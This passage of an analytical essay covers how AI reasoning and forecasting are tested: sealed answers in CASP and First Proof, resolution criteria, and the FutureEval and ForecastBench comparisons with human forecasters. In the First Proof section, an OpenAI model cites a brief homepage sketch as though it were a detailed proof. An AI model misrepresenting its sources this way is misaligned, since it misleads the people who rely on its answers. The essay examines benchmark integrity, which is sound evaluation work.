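Cryptography may eventually prove which model wrote an answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a company can commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Users currently can't check this, so a routing service could secretly substitute a cheaper model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times, so an answer that costs $1 to compute would cost roughly $70 to $95 more to prove. That is affordable for one important forecast but not for thousands.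 The proof also wouldn't reveal how many other answers the user had requested. For now, having an independent organiser run the model is simpler.

### Hiding the answers: CASP

If an answer already exists but nobody has published it, organisers can seal the answer instead of the forecast and get a result within weeks.

The best-known example is CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), which has tested predictions of protein structures every two years since 1994. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape by experiment can take years. Laboratories that have solved a structure, or expect to soon, give CASP the amino acid sequence and hold back the shape. Teams submit their predictions before a deadline. Assessors compare the predictions with the real structure without knowing which team made which one.

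CASP also limits a team's ability to pick out its best prediction after the event. A team can submit up to five models of a protein but has to mark one as its first choice, and the main rankings use that one.

In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4 out of 100 on a measure of how much of a predicted protein chain is in the right place. Predictions that score around 90 are roughly as accurate as experimental results. On the hardest proteins its median was 87, compared with about 60 for the best system two years earlier. Leakage and lucky selection are poor explanations for this result, because every team received the same sequences and the organisers scored all the entries.

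One of the proteins offered even stronger evidence, because nobody yet knew its structure and so nobody could have leaked it. Andrei Lupas's laboratory in Germany had X-ray data on the protein but had failed for about a decade to work out the structure. With AlphaFold's prediction, the laboratory solved it in half an hour.

By the 2024 round, predicting the shape of a single protein chain was mostly routine, and many leading teams built on AlphaFold. CASP had moved on to harder problems, such as large protein complexes, and RNA, where predictions were much less accurate. For some complexes, the organisers at first also withheld how many copies of each protein were present, since those numbers are part of the answer.

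### First Proof

Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to mathematics in *First Proof*. They chose ten questions they had answered in their own research but not published. They posted the questions with the answers encrypted, then released the answers on 13 February 2026. Encryption hides a text, as a digest does, but anyone with the key can recover it.

The answers were hidden, but some of the material behind them was already public. A brief sketch of the first proof had been on its author's homepage for some time, and an OpenAI model found it and cited it as if it were a detailed proof. On the tenth question, the best AI solution was better than the human one, but the human author then found the main idea in an older paper. Both cases resemble Co-Scientist's result on virus tails, where much of the "unpublished" answer was already in print.

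The organisers had also tried the questions on commercial systems beforehand. They opted out of having their data used for training, but knew that Google would keep it for three days and OpenAI for 30 days.

Scoring was the weakest part of this first round. There were no formal grades, and participants ran their own systems. Harvard FAS reports that some solutions were nearly impossible to check and that it could be hard to tell how much mathematicians had helped. OpenAI at first thought its answer to the second problem was probably right, but concluded it was wrong after seeing the official commentary.

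*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers ran every system themselves in the second round. Each system got 24 hours and one attempt, with no human help. The organisers gave the solutions animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, so that the 30 expert referees would not know which system had written each one. Together, the four systems solved seven of the ten problems.

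This time the preliminary tests used only services that kept no data. This removed one way the problems could leak, but it meant the organisers could not try them on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was not available on those terms. They dropped two candidate problems, one because a model immediately reduced it to a known result, and the other because a search found a paper that quickly led to the answer.

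The people who contributed the problems also had to record beforehand how new and difficult their solutions were. Richard Schwartz wrote that a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof of a related conjecture could probably solve his problem fairly quickly, but that without that knowledge the work might take years. He would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own. Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting his earlier proof. Because Schwartz wrote his statement before the systems solved the problem, hindsight could not have led him to understate or exaggerate the achievement.

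Even with sealed answers and blind referees, the test left room to choose how many problems to count. ProofCouncil, a system built by an academic team, lost its answer to one problem to a technical fault. The team's paper, *ProofCouncil* (2026), reports six correct answers out of ten but excludes that problem from its further analysis, which raises the score from 60% to 67%. The paper discloses the exclusion, and it is reasonable to separate a lost connection from a failure of reasoning. A rule for such faults, written before the test, would have removed the choice.

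First Proof (2026) reports that in the third round, held in October 2026, ProofCouncil solved nine of ten problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. A system based on Kimi K3, a model with published weights, solved none. Wrong answers now lowered a system's score, so it could do better by leaving a problem blank than by guessing. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the models behind each system and links to the system's prompt or code and its full logs, which is the kind of record a sealed forecast by a model needs.

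These scores measure how well AI can prove results that people have already proved. The third-round problems had known solutions of at most 12 pages, whereas someone facing an open problem doesn't know whether a short proof exists. Abouzaid and colleagues say they don't yet have a concrete way to test whether AI can come up with interesting new conjectures.

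## Resolution criteria and forecasting tournaments

Sealing a forecast fixes its wording, but people can still disagree about whether it came true. Resolution criteria reduce this risk by stating in advance which outcome and which source will settle the forecast.

A common check on resolution criteria is the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who could see the future perfectly could answer it without asking what it means. "Will ports come under growing pressure from attackers?" fails, because the clairvoyant would have to ask which ports, what counts as pressure, and growing since when.

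A question that passes the clairvoyance test also needs a source that will be available when the question is resolved, because the person who resolves it won't be clairvoyant. "Will a government secretly order a cyberattack on a European port before July?" passes the test, but whoever has to resolve it might never learn the answer.

### From a warning to a question

Take once more the line "Ports and logistics firms will come under growing pressure from attackers." One question an evaluator could draw from it is whether a cyberattack will close a large port. These invented criteria would make that question resolvable:

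| Part | Criterion | What people could otherwise argue about |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A cyberattack stops all loading and unloading of ships at a port | Whether a stolen customer list is "pressure" |
| Threshold | The stoppage lasts at least 24 hours without a break, at one of the 20 EU ports that handled the most containers in 2025, according to Eurostat | Whether a small harbour is "large", or an hour's outage a closure |
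| Deadline | The 24 hours begin and end between 1 March and 30 June 2027, Brussels time | Whether an attack in August means the forecast was "only early" |
| Source | The port authority's statements or, if it makes none, matching reports from two of Reuters, AP and AFP, published by 31 July | Whether an anonymous post is enough |
| Edge cases | A shutdown ordered as a precaution during a cyberattack counts. A strike does not, nor does the closure of only some terminals | Whether the attackers or the port's managers "closed" it |
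| Silence | If these sources report no such closure by 31 July, the answer is no | Whether a closure may have gone unreported |
| Annulment | The organisers drop the question only if the port authority contradicts itself and has not corrected this by 31 July | Whether an awkward result is a reason to drop it |

Under these rules, neither ransomware in a shipping line's booking system nor an attack that closes Rotterdam for 20 hours resolves the question as yes. The second exclusion may seem harsh to a forecaster who predicted the attack. An evaluator who cares about shorter closures can add a second question with a six-hour threshold, as long as they do so before March.

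The model never gave a probability for a port closure, and rewriting its original line as a question does not supply one. The evaluator therefore has to show the model the finished question, including its resolution criteria, and ask for a probability. If the evaluator instead interprets "growing pressure" as 30%, the score measures the evaluator's guess.

Even experienced organisers have to drop questions. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in the spring 2026 season of FutureEval, its tournament for AI forecasters. Only one of the 30 was among the 100 questions that human professionals also answered, so annulments could hardly have affected the comparison between the professionals and the AI forecasters.

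### Did Zelensky wear a suit?

In 2025 Polymarket ran a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. Zelensky had dressed in military style since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. On 24 June he wore a black jacket and matching trousers to a NATO summit in The Hague. Several news outlets called this a suit, but other people said it wasn't one because of its cut.

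The criteria relied on a consensus of credible reporting but didn't define "suit" or "consensus". By the end, people had traded more than $200 million on the question. Polymarket leaves disputes to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA. Holders with more tokens get more votes, and they may have bet on the market themselves. The voters settled the question as no.

Everyone had the photographs of Zelensky's outfit, but the question didn't make clear what counted as a suit. A forecaster who foresaw in May exactly what he would wear, and gave "yes" 90% on that basis, would have scored a Brier score of 0.81 because the question resolved "no". A simple rule such as "Reuters describes the outfit as a suit in a news report" would have made the question much better, even though it is a poor definition of a suit.

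### When a program decides

Tests with thousands of questions need automatic resolution. A program can resolve a question about a share price or an interest rate by looking up a number, but for news events it has to read reports and interpret the criteria. Metaculus fully automates its MiniBench contests. *Announcing Metaculus Summer 2026 FutureEval Bot Tournament* describes MiniBench as a series of two-week tournaments with about 60 questions each, mainly meant to give bot builders quick feedback.

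Nikos Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch estimated in 2026 that their system, which uses language models to write and resolve questions, resolved about 95% of them correctly. The remaining errors matter a lot at the top of a leaderboard. If 5% of questions are resolved wrongly, a forecaster who always gives 100% to what really happens will average a Brier score of 0.05 instead of 0. Under the log score, a single wrong resolution gives that forecaster a score of minus infinity.

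Resolution errors that lean in one direction are worse than random ones, which at least affect every forecaster. A program that finds no report of an event will tend to answer "no", which helps forecasters who lean towards no. If the same language model makes the forecasts and resolves the questions, it may misread a criterion the same way both times and wrongly mark its own forecast correct. The organisers can have people check a random sample of resolutions and publish the error rate. Checking only the answers that entrants complain about isn't enough, because entrants rarely complain about errors in their favour.

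### What clear questions leave out

Precise resolution criteria can shift a test towards questions that are easy to settle. For *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 builders of successful forecasting bots. One described a bot that gave a 90% probability to the answer "29 cities" after loading an image of the relevant website and counting 29 dots. The tournament was right to reward this excellent research, but looking up an answer is very different from judging whether a war will spread.

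The essay *Bloomberg Terminals for the Rest of Us* argues that making forecasts faster and more accurate won't by itself make them useful. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) similarly argues that decision-makers need to know why something is likely and what would change its chances, which they can't learn from the probability of a single outcome.

Asking several clear questions about a vague concern is a partial remedy. Someone worried about "pressure" on ports could ask about closures, the number of attacks reported to regulators, and the price of cyber insurance. None of these questions captures the whole concern, but a forecaster who does well on all of them probably understands something about it. The questions take work to write, and they still won't cover a surprise nobody thought of.

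### The IARPA tournament

The best evidence that some people forecast better than others comes from a tournament run under rules like these. From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, asked nearly 500 questions about world affairs. One was whether the European Union would officially grant Serbia candidate status by 31 December 2011. Most questions ran for between a month and a year. Five research teams had to submit probabilities every day, so the organisers had a dated record of every change in their forecasts.

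The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. It recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to conditions such as working alone or in a group, with or without a short training course. In their 2015 book *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that groups were on average 23% more accurate than individuals. The project combined its volunteers' forecasts by formula and beat IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. IARPA then dropped the other teams.

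After the first year the project picked out its best 58 forecasters from about 2,800, roughly the top 2%, and called them superforecasters. Their average Brier score that year was 0.125, against 0.185 for the other volunteers. (The book gives 0.25 and 0.37, because it uses an older version of the score that runs from 0 to 2.)

The researchers chose the 58 for their first-year scores, so this first-year gap is no evidence of skill. If luck had put the 58 on top, they would have fallen back to the average in the second year, and only about one would have made the top 2% again. Instead, about 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2% from one year to the next, and the group's lead grew. Over the whole tournament, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary volunteers looking 100 days ahead.

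Luck therefore cannot plausibly explain the group's results as a whole, but talent is not the only other explanation. After the first year, the project put superforecasters in teams together, and Tetlock and Gardner report that they became 50% more accurate on average. Across all forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was about 0.65. If scores follow a bell curve, that correlation would keep only about 27% of the top group in place, so the new teams probably account for much of the gap between that figure and the 70% who stayed.

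### FutureEval: bots against professionals

FutureEval applies the same approach to machines. In the spring 2026 season, Metaculus opened a new question every two hours and closed it an hour and a half later, so the bots had to answer at all hours without human help. The questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. Since nobody knew the answers, the bots couldn't find them in training text or search results.

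Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chooses for their records on its site, answered a random sample of the bots' questions. They had three days for each question and could discuss it among themselves. Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots, which answered in the last 90 minutes before each question closed.

To compare the two sides, Metaculus combines each into a team, for yes-or-no questions by taking the median probability. It then calculates a head-to-head score:

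score = 100 × ln(probability the bots gave to what happened ÷ probability the professionals gave to it)

If the professionals gave 80% to something that happened and the bots gave it 60%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.75), or −29. Zero means the teams did equally well. These are the averages for the bot team, with the spring and earlier figures from *FutureEval Spring Results* and the summer ones from Wilson:

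| Season | Average score | 95% confidence interval | How much less probability the bots gave to what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 9% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 18% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 (worked out from the p-value) | 0.3% |

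The last column is a geometric average and only approximate, since the tournament also includes questions with numerical answers.

For the first year the bots showed no clear improvement against the professionals, and some of their early mistakes were elementary. In the 2024 season covered by *Can AI Outpredict Humans?*, Metaculus asked for forecasts of an event and, separately, of the two outcomes that made it up. The bot team's probabilities for the two parts added up to 1.24 times its probability for the whole, compared with 1.02 times for the professionals. Between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, the bots closed most of their gap with the professionals, a change far too large to be noise.

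The summer p-value of 0.935 means that if the teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear 93.5% of the time. This doesn't prove that they are equal, because the interval includes a lead of about six points for either side. But the interval does rule out a gap like the one in 2025.

### How Metaculus picks its ten bots

Metaculus picked its team of ten from the 173 spring bots using only questions the professionals did not get, as it has done since early 2025, to keep lucky scores out of the comparison. This method left out a bot called cassi, which finished sixth in the tournament as a whole. Cassi was the fourth-best bot on the questions shared with the professionals, so an organiser who wanted a flattering result would have included it.

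The split also allows a small version of the test that the superforecasters passed. Six of the ten bots chosen on one set of questions were also among the ten best on the other. Luck alone would produce an overlap of 0.6 bots on average. The overlap is good evidence that the leading bots have skill the others lack, though many of the others ran on old or cheap models and were easy to beat.

The choice of team size also affects the score. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. So "AI matches professional forecasters" is true of a selected group of bots, much as the professionals are a selected group of people, but it would be false of the average bot.

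Other comparisons also look better for people. In spring, the professionals gave the right answer a higher probability than the bots did on 64% of the questions. If each question were a coin toss, a share that high would occur by luck less than 1% of the time. The bots made up for this with larger margins on the questions they won. In the individual ranking, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot in spring, but only four did in summer.

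I would not use any of this to overturn the headline.

Counting wins ignores how confident each side was, so it can't reward forecasters for honest probabilities. Metaculus had settled on the head-to-head score long before these results came in.

The format of a question can also give bots points that don't reflect better forecasting. On numerical questions, forecasters submit a probability curve. If the answer must be a whole number, such as how many aircraft Airbus delivers in a month, a bot can put all its probability on whole numbers. People have to draw a smooth curve on a screen, so some of their probability goes to impossible values such as 61.5 aircraft. Metaculus changes the question type when it notices this. In spring, the bots beat the professionals by 3.47 points on numerical questions and lost on the other types, but the samples are small.

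### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) also uses only open questions but compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of the 500 questions in each round come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, such as Metaculus and Polymarket. A program generates the other half from databases on subjects such as share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts. Systems have to answer nearly all the questions, and a missing answer counts as a forecast of 50%, so an entrant can't gain by skipping the hard ones.

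Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead of an earlier set of models led by GPT-4.5. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced that AI had "likely reached parity". Its top system came from Cassi AI. If that system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise 41% of the time. The figures for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were 14% to 16%, weaker support for parity but still no evidence of a difference. The institute added that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

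This comparison has little data from human forecasters. In *The Copier Line*, an independent analysis of the benchmark's data, Dominus (2026) notes that 39 superforecasters answered once, on 21 July 2024, and that only 57 of their market questions have been settled. The AI systems answered different, later questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. Dominus checked whether the mix of questions had put the superforecasters at a disadvantage and found almost no effect.

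Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally forecast and update in teams. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project, sells superforecasts, but the IARPA experiments support its point about teams. A reader of the institute's earlier report made the opposite objection, that comparing one model with the median of a crowd is unfair to the model because medians usually beat individuals. The fairest test would compare the best human team with the best AI system, with both updating as news comes in. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would at least replace the old human forecasts.

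### Copying the crowd

ForecastBench shows entrants the market's price for each market question, taken ten days before forecasts are due, so a system can do well by repeating that price. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

Dominus worked out what a pure copier would score. The benchmark reports results on an index where always answering 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. These are the scores on market questions in August 2026:

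| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price shown, unchanged | 70.9 |
| Anyone who submits the price on the day forecasts are due | 72.3 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The test models' performance came almost entirely from the market price, and they would have done better by copying it exactly. Of 527 entries with enough settled questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests.

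That correction is right for anyone searching the whole list for a winner. But other people had already singled out Cassi's system and the superforecasters before Dominus ran the analysis, so it is fair to test those two separately. Both then beat the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Copying is a serious problem for most of the leaderboard, but it doesn't explain well how the top system outscored even the latest price. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned using them.

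The institute rescales all scores on the index as new questions are settled, so the superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August even though their forecasts hadn't changed. Anyone who compares a bot's August score with the superforecasters' April score will wrongly conclude that the bot is well behind.

FutureEval prevents bots from copying the professionals, but not from looking up a prediction market on the same subject. Doing so may be sensible for a forecaster, but it means that a good score can't show how well the bots would do on a subject where no human crowd has made a forecast, such as the effect of a secret policy proposal.

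### Rankings from smaller contests

Bots also enter the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. In August 2026 they held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville, who works with one of the competing companies, considers these results more like those of an exhibition than those of a strict head-to-head contest.

A forecaster's relative standing can depend heavily on which competitors are counted. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a simple bot run by Metaculus came 33rd of 1,130 people in the spring cup, which puts it in the top 3%. It also came 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, which puts it in the bottom half of that group.

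Human forecasters' wins in small contests can also be doubtful evidence of skill. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives the superforecasters a Brier score of 0.086 on 16 races, against 0.101 for the market. The company used forecasts from the day before the election, so they predate the results. But the superforecasters were more confident than the market about Democrats in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, and all four won. One national swing could explain most of the superforecasters' lead, so the 16 races are closer to a handful of independent tests.

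### Easy questions and near dates

Parity also depends on the kind of question. By July, early results ranked 17 entries above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's database questions. The institute says language models may have an advantage on these questions, which reward looking up a lot of data and working out how often something has happened before. It considers market questions a better test of judgment about one-off events. Good Judgment replies that some market questions are database questions too, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

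Nearly all this evidence comes from forecasts that look only weeks or months ahead. FutureEval's spring questions were all due to be settled by May. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* pointed out in April that the benchmark's settled questions were mostly those with the shortest horizons, which is unavoidable in a young benchmark. Skill at forecasting three months ahead may carry over to forecasting five years ahead, but forecasters get much less feedback over the longer period, and small errors have more time to add up. An AI system's scenario for 2031 can't be scored in full before then, but its author can write resolvable questions about what the scenario implies for next year and score those first.
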